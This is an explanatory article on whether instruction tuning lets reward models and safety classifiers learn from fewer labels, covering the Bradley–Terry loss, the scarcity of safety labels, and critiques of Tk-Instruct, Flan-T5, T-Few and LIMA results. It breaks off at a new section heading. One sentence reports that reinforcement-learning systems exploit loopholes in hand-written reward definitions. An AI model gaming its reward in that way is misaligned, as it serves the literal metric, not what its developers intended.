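# Instruction tuning and small datasets: how it helps reward models and safety classifiers

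## Reward models, safety classifiers and the shortage of labels

A reward model is a language model that gives a response a score meant to reflect how good people would judge it. A safety classifier, also known as a guard model, labels a prompt or a response as allowed or not allowed under a stated policy. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and safety classifiers to screen what users send and what chatbots answer. Both learn from examples that people have judged, and these judgements are called labels. Labels are slow and expensive to collect, and for safety questions they can be hard to get at all. Researchers have therefore looked for starting models that need fewer labels to learn a new judgement. One candidate is a model that has already gone through instruction tuning, which is training on many tasks written as instructions.

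### From a base model to an instruction-tuned one

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it gets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model might carry on with the same question about Germany, because questions often come in lists. An instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

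Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights, and produces a new one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples contain outputs that the model should reproduce. The most common form of SFT is instruction tuning, in which each example pairs a written instruction with the desired output. For example, the instruction "Decide whether this review is positive or negative: The battery died within a week" might be paired with the output "Negative". Other examples may ask for a translation or a summary. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to the desired output given the instruction. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is the same as in the original next-token training. The main change, as Lambert explains, is that developers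 mask the instruction (exclude it from the loss) so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions.

The review example is itself a simple judgement task, in which the model takes a text and outputs a verdict. It is therefore at least plausible that instruction tuning gives a model a head start on other judgement tasks.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and receives a reward, which is normally computed by a rule that an engineer has written. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), success is hard to define formally in many applications, and systems end up exploiting loopholes in the definitions that engineers do write. For example, nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about a divorce. So developers fit a model to human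 judgements and use its output as the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that training this reward model is an ordinary supervised-learning problem, and that developers can evaluate the model in isolation. Developers can therefore study how many labels a reward model needs without training a chatbot.

The usual label is a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a note of which is better. To learn from such pairs, a language model has to output a score, and out of the box it outputs something else. After reading a text it holds a long list of numbers, its last internal vector, and its output layer turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. Developers add a scalar head, a new linear layer that turns the vector into one number. If the vector is h, the score is r = w·h + b: multiply each entry of h by a weight, add up the results, and add a constant. For a vector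 of 4,096 entries that makes 4,096 weights and one constant, which is tiny next to the billions of weights in the rest of the model. But the head is new. No earlier training has shaped it, so the labels have to. (Some methods avoid the new layer and read the score from the probabilities of answer words such as "yes" and "no".)

The training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every item i has a strength p_i greater than zero, and that a judge picks i over j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). A scalar head can output negative numbers, so Lambert follows the common practice of writing p_i = e^(r_i), where the score r_i can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives

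P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, that means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

L = −log σ(r_good − r_bad)

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) write this loss in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)).

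Suppose the model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the other one 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the annotator's choice. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, using the natural logarithm. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair pushes the two scores apart. Its size is 1 − σ(r_good − r_bad), the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. This is 0.31 in the example, 0.69 with the scores reversed, and about 0.05 once the gap has grown to 3. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin changes the model very little, so a thousand labels on easy pairs can be much less useful than a thousand on hard ones.

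The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, and the constant b in the head cancels out. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.2 by itself doesn't mean that a response is good.

### The same safety judgement in two formats

The missing zero is a problem for safety, where someone has to decide whether a text may pass. A head that outputs classes solves this directly. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built at Google for ads that become offensive next to a particular search query. In the larger model, one fully connected layer turns the final vector into probabilities for "Offensive" and "Not Offensive". Each training example is a single case with a single label, and the usual loss for such a head is minus the logarithm of the probability on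 the correct label. If the model gives 0.8 to "Offensive" for an ad that the raters marked offensive, the loss is 0.22.

The same label can also become a preference pair. Askell and colleagues take a context C with a correct label A and an incorrect label B, and treat C followed by A as a better text than C followed by B. For example, if a user asks for help secretly reading a partner's private messages and the policy forbids it, the good text is the request followed by "not allowed" and the bad text is the request followed by "allowed". The Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to score the first text higher. To classify a new request, the model scores it with each label, and the label with the higher score is chosen. The scores don't need a meaningful zero because the comparison is always between two labels on the same request.

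Mathematically, this changes little, since the σ of the score difference is the probability of "not allowed" and its negative logarithm is the ordinary two-class loss. Askell and colleagues concede that predicting directly whether each example is correct would be more natural for binary questions. They used pairs so that one architecture could handle both yes/no questions and rankings, which made it convenient to study transfer between the two.

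Safety labels can also compare two responses to a dangerous request, marking the refusal as better than the response that gives instructions. Such a pair carries less information about the policy because it ranks the responses without showing whether either is acceptable.

### Why safety labels are few

Good preference labels are expensive, and labels for safety pose further difficulties. Askell and colleagues had in mind fine-tuning datasets that typically hold thousands to tens of thousands of preference pairs, and they warn that the datasets needed for alignment may be small because they require high-quality human feedback.

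Some judgements need experts, who don't always agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and reached the same verdict 71 to 77% of the time. Developers must therefore either pay for several opinions per case or accept noisy labels, which make it hard to tell whether a model that disagrees with one clinician has made a mistake.

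Annotators without clinical training need precise instructions, which are hard to write. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when annotators at OpenAI ranked responses to messages about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number. The number would have been useless to anyone in another country. Fixing such errors often means relabelling the data.

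Labels also go out of date when policies change. A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of hand-picked examples and is not given the text of the policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It can only infer the rule from the examples, so a new rule requires new examples and new training. *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023) formalises this problem. A developer has plenty of labelled data for n safety rules but only k examples for a new one, and has to train a classifier that does as well as possible on the new rule. Policies differ between places too. A video game forum may want to catch posts about cheating, which almost no one else needs to detect. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (2023) therefore argues for small datasets that an individual or small organisation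 could put together for one policy, instead of a universal classifier trained on millions of examples.

Harmful content is also rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sampled user prompts at OpenAI for *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* and found that 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful content with threats. At the lower rate, an annotator would have to read nearly 600,000 random prompts to find a hundred examples. OpenAI's more recent figures for ChatGPT are similar, with signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages and signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%. Kumar and colleagues report that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they review is harmless.

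Developers can use an existing classifier to choose which texts to label. Markov and colleagues send annotators the texts that their current classifier scores as likely violations, and those it scores close to 0.5. A new category has no classifier yet, so they had to start from synthetic examples written by a language model.

It is debatable how much longer human labels will be the bottleneck, since language models now write and judge a lot of training data. For preference data, Lambert describes the evidence as mixed, because academic work finds synthetic preferences comparable to human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as part of their input, so they need no new labels when it changes, but OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform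 better. Even a method that relies mostly on AI feedback needs some human judgements to check it against. Mu and colleagues, for example, labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the prompts for their automatic grader.

### Two meanings of "small dataset"

An instruction-tuned reward model or safety classifier is trained on two datasets, either of which can be small. One contains the labels for the task, which are preference pairs for a reward model and texts marked as allowed or not allowed for a safety classifier. The other contains the instruction-tuning examples, which may have nothing to do with safety. A developer might take a model tuned on a million instructions and train it on 200 safety labels. Another might tune a base model on a thousand instructions and then train it on 50,000 preference pairs. Both use a small dataset, but the first case tests whether a classifier can learn from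 few labels, while the second tests whether a little instruction tuning helps a reward model.

Instruction-tuning examples and judgement labels also differ in cost. A developer can pay for instruction-tuning examples once, or download a checkpoint that someone else has tuned, and then build any number of classifiers from the tuned model. Judgement labels apply to only one policy and may become useless when that policy is replaced. It can therefore make sense to use many instruction examples to save a few hundred judgement labels. Below, "few labels" always refers to judgement labels, and "few instruction examples" refers to the tuning set.

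### Measuring how many labels a method saves

Sample efficiency is how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. For a reward model, accuracy usually means the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. Accuracy can be misleading for a safety classifier, because if 0.04% of prompts violate the policy, a classifier that flags nothing is right 99.96% of the time. Researchers therefore test on sets with a higher share of violations, or use a measure such as F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are violations with the share of violations that the classifier flags.

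To compare two starting checkpoints, researchers can train from each on 10 labels, then 20, 50, 100 and so on, and plot accuracy against the number of labels. They can then measure the gap between the curves as either the difference in accuracy at the same number of labels or the difference in the number of labels needed to reach the same accuracy. The invented figures below show how much these two measurements can differ.

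| Judgement labels | Accuracy from a base checkpoint | Accuracy from an instruction-tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 70% |
| 300 | 70% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 14,000 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With 100 labels, instruction tuning raises accuracy by ten points to 70%, and it saves 200 labels because the base checkpoint needs 300 to reach the same accuracy. With 10,000 labels, it raises accuracy by only half a point but saves 4,000 labels, because learning curves flatten and even a tiny gain near the top takes a lot of extra data. The relative saving still shrinks, since the base checkpoint needs three times as many labels in the first case and 1.4 times as many in the second.

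Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, worked out a way to reduce the comparison to one number of labels. They were comparing classifiers with a new output head to classifiers that fill in an answer word, but the method carries over to any two models. It takes the band of accuracies that both curves reach, measures the area between the curves inside that band, and divides by the band's height:

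average saving = 1 / (a_max − a_min) × ∫ [n_1(a) − n_2(a)] da

Here n_1(a) and n_2(a) are the numbers of labels that the two models need to reach accuracy a, and the integral runs from a_min to a_max. Accuracy levels at which the second model needs more labels than the first reduce its measured advantage. The result is in labels, which is useful for budgeting, but it depends heavily on the top of the accuracy range, where the curves are flat and the horizontal distances between them are long. Le Scao and Rush note that on large datasets a benefit can stay similar in labels while it shrinks in performance.

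With few labels, results depend heavily on chance. The particular 50 examples in the training set and the random starting weights of a new head can each matter as much as the checkpoint. Le Scao and Rush ran every configuration four times, then recomputed the saving for all 16 ways of leaving out one run of each model, to see how far the estimate moved. They also set aside between 50 and 500 labelled examples per task for development, meaning for choices made during training. An experiment that trains on 50 examples and uses 500 more to choose settings has used 550 labels, and a developer facing a new safety rule may not have that many.

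Finding out whether instruction tuning reduces the number of labels that reward models and safety classifiers need, and by how much, requires comparing a base checkpoint with an instruction-tuned one when both learn the same judgement from the same labels. If the instruction-tuned one needs fewer, the saving could come from practice on many tasks, more useful internal vectors, or an output format that suits the judgement. Developers might also save more labels with another kind of preparation, such as an added stage of training on cheap public comparisons.

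## Training on many tasks first, and how many labels it saves on a new one

Training a model on other tasks before the target task is an older idea than instruction tuning. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers went from using a single earlier task to using well over a thousand, and towards the end of that period a few of them measured how many labels this saves. Most of these measurements used models with 3 to 11 billion weights, which newer models have since overtaken. Their numbers are out of date, but the experiments still show what a fair comparison has to control for.

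### From one practice task to more than a thousand

In 2018 Jason Phang, Thibault Févry and Samuel Bowman proposed STILTs, short for supplementary training on intermediate labelled-data tasks. They first fine-tuned a pretrained model such as BERT on a task with plenty of labels, for example deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. The intermediate training helped most when the target task had few labels, but a developer had to guess which intermediate task would suit the target.

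MUPPET, which Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues published in 2021, avoided having to guess by training on about 50 datasets at once, in a stage called pre-finetuning. Pre-finetuning on only a handful of tasks tended to make the model worse, and it began to help at around 15 tasks. The training examples contained no instructions, which is why *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this kind of multi-task training from instruction tuning.

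FLAN added instructions to multi-task training. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions, tuned a model with 137 billion weights on them, and tested it on types of task they had left out of the tuning. The tuned model did much better than the untuned one, and they report that it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model got worked examples. T0, also from autumn 2021, applied a similar method to Google's text-to-text model T5. Super-NaturalInstructions followed in 2022 with 1,613 tasks, each with a written definition, and the models tuned on it are called Tk-Instruct. The Flan 2022 collection, from Longpre and colleagues, merges most of these sources into 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples.

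FLAN and T0 were designed for zero-shot use, in which a model does a new task from the instruction alone. Someone building a safety classifier usually has some labels, perhaps 50 or 500, and wants to know how well a model trained on them will perform.

### Turning a labelled dataset into instruction examples

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One row of an entailment dataset contains a sentence about Brazil's steps against deforestation since 1987, a second sentence stating that Brazil began to act in the early 1990s, and the label 0, for "does not follow". Super-NaturalInstructions turns this row into an instruction example as follows.

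1. A person writes a definition of the task, once for the whole dataset. It explains that the input is two sentences, asks whether the first entails the second, and fixes the permitted answers as 1 and 0.
2. The same person picks two solved examples from the dataset.
3. A program joins the definition, the two solved examples and the new pair of sentences into one long input.
4. The label becomes a piece of text, "0", which the model has to write.

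For a safety classifier, the definition would be the policy, and the answers might be "allowed" and "not allowed". The same preamble goes in front of every row, so someone can spend an hour writing it carefully and use it to convert thousands of labeled examples to this format. The preamble also slows training because it makes each example longer. *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (Gupta, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset in which the instructions made the average example about four times as long.

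Other collections use several templates per dataset, so that a model doesn't come to depend on one wording. Longpre and colleagues varied where the instruction appears, how the parts are separated, and whether the input lists the possible answers. They also reversed some tasks, for example by using question-answer pairs to train the model to write a question that fits a given answer. When they left out the reversed tasks, the tuned model's zero-shot score on MMLU, a 57-subject exam not used in tuning, fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Its score on tasks used in tuning stayed at 73.8.

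As the number of tasks grew, scores on tasks inside the tuning set peaked at around 200 tasks and then slipped, while scores on outside tasks kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks. A new safety policy is an outside task, so its developer should look for a checkpoint tuned on a wide variety of tasks.

### An experiment on 119 new tasks

Gupta and colleagues studied how many labels an instruction-tuned model needs to match a base model trained on all of them. The base model was T5-3B, which has 3 billion weights. The instruction-tuned model was Tk-Instruct 3B, made by tuning T5-3B on 75,700 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, 100 from each of 757 tasks.

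They then fine-tuned on 119 tasks from the same collection that were not among the 757. These included 24 entailment tasks, 18 that ask for a title, 14 that ask what a pronoun or a blank refers to, and 13 that ask whether a text answers a question. They used up to 10, 100, 200 or 1,000 examples per task, or all that were available. The full set has 374,745 examples. Using up to 200 per task gives about 22,100 (5.9%), and up to 1,000 gives about 94,900 (25.3%).

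For each amount of data, single-task training produced a separate model for each of the 119 tasks, while multi-task training produced one model from the pooled examples of all the tasks.

The score is ROUGE-L, which compares the model's text with a reference text through their longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Skier skis down the mountain" and the model writes "A skier goes down the mountain". The common subsequence is "skier down the mountain", four words. That is 4/5 of the reference (recall, R) and 4/6 of the output (precision, P), and the usual way to combine them gives

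F = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.73

When the right answer is one word, the score is 1 or 0, so its average is the accuracy. The results below are averages over the 119 tasks, multiplied by 100.

| Examples per new task | Tk-Instruct, single-task | T5, single-task | Tk-Instruct, multi-task | T5, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 (3%) | 65.93 | | 66.78 | |
| up to 200 (6%) | 68.34 | 64.29 (control) | 70.40 | 65.63 (control) |
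| up to 1,000 (25%) | 71.71 | 68.91 | 73.14 | 68.10 |
| all | 72.04 | 70.99 | 74.68 | |

The entries marked "control" come from a T5 first trained on the 757 tasks without instructions. The other T5 entries come from a T5 without this training. Tk-Instruct scored 54.30 without any training on the new tasks. Training on ten examples per task raised the score only to about 56, which is the average of the category scores for single-task training in the paper's appendix.

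### What the 6% figure compares

The abstract reports that an instruction-tuned model reaches the state of the art with 6% of the data, but this compares one Tk-Instruct model trained on all 119 tasks together (70.40) with the average of 119 separate T5 models trained on all the data (70.99). A model that learns 24 entailment tasks at once can use what it learns from one of them on the others. Someone whose only data is 200 labels for a single policy doesn't get that benefit.

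When both models are trained on one task at a time, Tk-Instruct scores 68.34 at 6% (up to 200 examples per task), so sharing between tasks accounts for about two points of the headline score. Tk-Instruct passes 70.99 somewhere between 200 and 1,000 examples per task. The fairer number to quote comes from the closest match in the table, where Tk-Instruct with up to 200 examples comes within 0.6 points of T5 with up to 1,000 (68.91). Tk-Instruct uses less than a quarter of the labels, which is still a large saving.

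Comparing against a model trained on all the data also makes any method that gets close look better than it is. T5 already scores 68.91 with a quarter of the examples, and the remaining 280,000 add only two points. With equal numbers of labels, Tk-Instruct's advantage in single-task training shrinks from 2.8 points at 25% of the data to 1.05 points at 100%.

The plain T5 has no result at 200 examples or fewer, the range that matters most to someone with few labels.

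Training length may also have favoured Tk-Instruct. In every run, Gupta and colleagues trained the model on each example twice, regardless of the number of examples, and their settings imply one weight update for every two examples. So 200 examples give at most 200 updates, and ten examples give about ten, which probably explains why ten did so little. A base model might get more out of 200 labels if it went through them ten times, so some of the apparent saving in labels could be a saving in training steps.

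It is harder to judge how much chance affected the results. Each average rests on about 11,800 test examples, so the choice of test examples adds little error. But the 952 single-task models work out to exactly one for each task and setting, so there is no way to tell how much a score would change with a different draw of 200 training examples.

The 75,700 examples for the 757 practice tasks also needed labels. Adding the 22,100 for the new tasks brings the total to nearly 98,000, slightly more than T5 used at 25%, although a developer has to label the practice examples only once, if at all.

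### The control without instructions

Tk-Instruct differs from T5 both in being trained on 757 tasks and in being trained with instructions. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gupta and colleagues trained T5 on the same 757 tasks using only the inputs and outputs, as in MUPPET. They then fine-tuned it on up to 200 examples of each new task, again without instructions.

In single-task training, the control scored 64.29 and Tk-Instruct scored 68.34. The 64.29 looks like an error, because the control's category scores average 65.29, so the true gap is probably three points rather than four. With half as many examples (100 per task), Tk-Instruct scored 65.93, still above the control. The instructions therefore add something beyond practice on many tasks.

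It is less clear at which stage the instructions help. Tk-Instruct had them both during the initial training on many tasks and during training on the new tasks, while the control had none at either stage. On a new task, Tk-Instruct could read a definition and two solved examples, but the control had to infer the rule from 200 input-output pairs alone. A plain T5 given the same definition might have closed part of the gap without any training on other tasks, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this. The answer matters in practice because adding a policy to the input takes far less work than finding or training an instruction-tuned model.

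In multi-task training the gap is larger, at 70.40 against 65.63, but part of the control's disadvantage has little to do with learning from few labels. Without instructions, nothing in the input shows which of the 119 tasks to do. Three of the entailment tasks give the model a statement and three candidate sentences. The correct answer is the sentence that follows from the statement in one task, the sentence that contradicts it in another, and the sentence that does neither in the third. A model that sees only the sentences has to guess which one is wanted. T5 with up to 1,000 examples per task scored 0.41, 0.40 and 0.33 on these three tasks in multi-task training, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Trained on each task separately, it scored between 0.88 and 0.97.

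### Which kinds of task gained

The same problem distorts the results by category. The table shows scores for models trained on up to 1,000 examples per task, a setting that includes a plain T5 for comparison.

| Category | T5, single-task | Tk-Instruct, single-task | T5, multi-task | Tk-Instruct, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 77.8 | 80.3 | 67.2 | 84.2 |
| Coreference (what a word refers to) | 68.6 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
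| Data to text | 50.9 | 57.8 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| Answerability | 78.8 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| Question rewriting | 71.0 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Title generation | 46.8 | 43.0 | 42.2 | 43.9 |

Gupta and colleagues single out entailment as the category that gains the most, at 17 points in multi-task training. In single-task training, where the model can't confuse one task with another, the gain is 2.5 points. Most of the 17 points therefore seem to come from telling the tasks apart, which a classifier for a single policy never has to do.

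The large losses reported for two tasks also come from a table error. According to the abstract, instruction tuning hurts question rewriting and title generation, and the main text puts the losses at 12 and 23 points in multi-task training. But the last four column headings in the table behind these figures don't match the scores beneath them, so the comparison for title generation uses T5's score on entailment. The appendix lists the same scores under the correct headings. There, the best score on question rewriting is 67.6 with instruction tuning and 67.9 without it, and the best score on title generation is 44.0 with it and 45.2 without it.

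Tk-Instruct scored almost four points lower than T5 on title generation in single-task training with up to 1,000 examples. Nearly half of that gap comes from one of the 18 tasks, on which T5 scored 0.31 and Tk-Instruct 0.01. A score that close to zero looks more like a fault in the set-up than a weakness in the model.

The answerability results are the most worrying for someone building a classifier, because many of these tasks ask for a yes or no under a written definition, as safety judgements do. Tk-Instruct scored higher than the plain T5 control with 200 examples (72.8 against 70.4), but T5 was ahead by 3.6 points with up to 1,000 examples and by 6 points with all the data. So starting from an instruction-tuned model can help when labels are few but hurt when they are plentiful, at least on some judgements.

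### Full datasets and longer training

Longpre and colleagues compared the two starting points under conditions more favorable to the base model. They fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 (T5 already tuned on the Flan 2022 collection) on one task at a time. Each run could last up to 100,000 steps of 128 examples, which gave a slower model ample time to improve. They saved the model every 20 steps and tested the version that did best on validation data.

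Flan-T5 did as well or better on all 12 tasks. On the seven included in the Flan tuning, it led by 1.0 to 16.7 points, but these leads are weak evidence of how much the tuning helps with new judgements, because Flan-T5 had already been trained on those tasks. On the five not included, such as medical entailment and questions about biomedical abstracts, it led by 0.0 to 2.6 points, with an average of 1.3. That average is close to the one point that Tk-Instruct gained over T5 with all the data, which suggests that unequal training time doesn't fully explain that gain.

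Longpre and colleagues plotted accuracy over the first 200 steps for the five outside tasks, but did not vary the amount of training data. Flan-T5's accuracy rose much faster and peaked higher. In *The Flan Collection*, a blog post about the paper, Longpre and Roberts (2023) infer that less task-specific data "may be necessary" for the same result. Fast learning makes that saving plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. A model that peaks after 50 steps has drawn at most 6,400 examples, so it did not need the rest of a large dataset. However, those examples came from a much larger pool, whereas a model trained on 200 labels sees the same ones repeatedly and may memorise them.

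The paper reports that on some tasks, usually those with little training data, Flan-T5 without fine-tuning on the task beat T5 fine-tuned on all the task's labels.

### Fifty labels per task

RAFT, a 2021 benchmark, is much closer to the situation of someone with a new policy. It has 11 classification tasks from practical work, such as spotting hate speech in tweets, recognising complaints, and deciding which papers belong in a systematic review. Each task has 50 labelled examples and no validation set, and the test labels are secret, so nobody can tune settings on extra labels.

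*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called T-Few for this kind of problem. It keeps the 11 billion weights of T0 fixed and trains only a small set of multipliers, which scale some of the model's internal numbers up or down. The multipliers start at 1, so they don't change the model's behaviour at first. Training runs for 1,000 steps with eight examples each. It took about half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about two dollars at the time.

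T-Few also changes the loss to suit classification. For each possible answer y, the model computes β(y), the average log-probability per token of that answer given the input. Averaging stops short answers from winning just because they are short. The added loss is

L = −log [ e^β(correct) / (e^β(correct) + Σ e^β(wrong)) ]

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. With only one wrong answer this becomes −log σ(β(correct) − β(wrong)), which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the average log-probability in place of the reward score. Another added term directly lowers the probability of wrong answers.

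On RAFT, T-Few scored 75.8%, above the human baseline of 73.5%. The best earlier methods were PET with 69.6% and SetFit with 66.9%. GPT-3, which read labelled examples in its prompt, scored 62.7%. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for nearly everything. The only major exception was a task with 77 classes, where they switched off part of the loss to save memory.

The RAFT results don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because T-Few differs from its rivals in its loss and its multipliers as well as its starting model. Liu and colleagues had pretrained the multipliers on the tasks used to train T0. Removing just the two extra loss terms lowered the score by 4.1 points on a separate set of tasks. T0 gave the best results in preliminary experiments with several pretrained models, but the paper has no figures for the others, and none for a T5 trained in the same way. RAFT therefore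 shows that 50 labels can be enough for a useful classifier when the starting model is instruction-tuned, but not how many a base model would have needed.

A second test by Liu and colleagues comes a little closer. It used nine datasets that T0 had not been trained on, with between 20 and 70 labels each. T0 scored 66.9% with no labels, and training it on the labels with T-Few raised that to 72.4%. The base version of T5 from which T0 was made scored 49.6%, 17 points below T0's score without labels, even though it had labelled examples in its prompt. But reading examples in a prompt is usually a weaker way to learn than training on them, so the 17 points can't be attributed to instruction tuning alone.

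These experiments also show how noisy results are with so few labels. Liu and colleagues drew five training sets per dataset. They fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller, 3-billion-weight T0 on COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning about causes. The middle half of the results spanned 11 points, more than most of the differences between starting models in this literature.

### Tests on current models

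An "instruct" checkpoint from 2026 has been through more kinds of training than Tk-Instruct or Flan-T5. Lambert describes post-training as a sequence of methods. Instruction tuning comes first and teaches the format and the basics of following instructions, followed by training on human preferences and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A developer who compares a current base model with its released instruct version is therefore measuring the combined effect of all three. Even that comparison isn't always possible. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) had to leave out Phi-4 because its base version had not been released, owing to safety concerns.

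That comparison covered several model families on a test of knowledge about how traits are distributed in populations. In every family, the instruct version matched or beat the base version overall, and on several tasks it scored above zero where the base version had scored zero. It did worse on a few tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families. A jump from zero often means that the base model had the knowledge but didn't answer in a form the test could mark, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

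*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, base models consistently beat their instruction-tuned versions when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples. The largest drop was 32.67%, for Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The instruction-tuned models matched or beat the base models when the prompt included a few solved examples. Base models also won on MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. So the better starting point can depend on the task and the prompt.

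Both studies prompted the models without training them, so they provide only limited evidence of how many labels instruction tuning saves. A few dozen training examples may be enough to teach a base model the answer format. If the instruction-tuned model's advantage comes mainly from already using that format, the advantage would then disappear.

*LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) tested instruction tuning on the analysis of business processes. In detecting anomalies in these processes, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 0.88 after fine-tuning on the task's own labels, and RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model, scored 0.85 after fine-tuning on them. A 70-billion-weight Llama that was instruction-tuned on related tasks, but had no labels for this one, scored 0.562. So when a task has plenty of labels, instruction tuning on related tasks is a poor substitute for them, even in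 a model almost nine times the size. The fine-tuned models had large amounts of data, however, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with 50 or 200 examples.

None of these three studies fine-tunes a current base model and its instruct version on the same small set of labels. Gupta and colleagues measured their savings on a 3-billion-parameter T5. The savings may be larger with current models, because instruct models now get far more instruction training, or smaller, because base models are now much stronger.

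## How small the instruction-tuning set can be

Tk-Instruct was trained on tens of thousands of instruction examples, and Flan-T5 on a collection of millions. Developers who can't use an existing instruction-tuned model, for instance because released models handle their users' language badly, need to know how few examples are enough.

### Tasks, examples per task, and quality

A set of 10,000 instruction examples could hold ten tasks with 1,000 examples each, or 1,000 tasks with ten each. In either case the answers could be careful or sloppy. When researchers report that a small set was enough, it matters whether they cut the number of tasks, the number of examples per task, or only the bad examples.

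*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately, testing T5-3B on the same 119 new tasks as Gupta and colleagues. Scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, up to the full 757, as in the Flan experiments. Adding examples of the same task stopped helping at 64. So about 48,000 examples (757 × 64) would give nearly all the benefit of that training set, and Gupta and colleagues were already past that point with 100 per task. Training on more tasks could also make up for using a smaller model. T5-large, with about a quarter of the weights, scored 48.0 after tuning on all 757 tasks, while T5-3B scored 48.4 after tuning on 128.

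Data quality is harder to study because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) point out in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* that most researchers train a model on the data and call the data good if the model performs well.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 400 question-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and added 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, each from a different task. For the Stack Exchange examples, they chose the highest-scoring questions whose top answer scored at least 10. They removed answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person,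 or referred to other answers.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won on the other 57%. The fifth model, Alpaca 65B, is the most informative about set size because it started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA and was trained on 52,000 examples. Workers generally preferred LIMA to Alpaca, but the two training sets differ in more than size, since a language model wrote Alpaca's responses.

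Zhou and colleagues then tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples, filtered Stack Exchange data beat unfiltered data by half a point. It also beat wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt is a "how to" question. Training on up to 16 times as much filtered data did not raise the grade. The filter removes short answers along with bad ones, so the half-point gain may not come from quality alone.

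LIMA's thousand training examples also left gaps. Only 13 of them showed the model declining a harmful request, and LIMA responded unsafely to 4 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. In longer conversations, 15 of its 42 responses failed. Adding 30 sample dialogues to the training set reduced this to 1 of 46.

### Choosing half a percent

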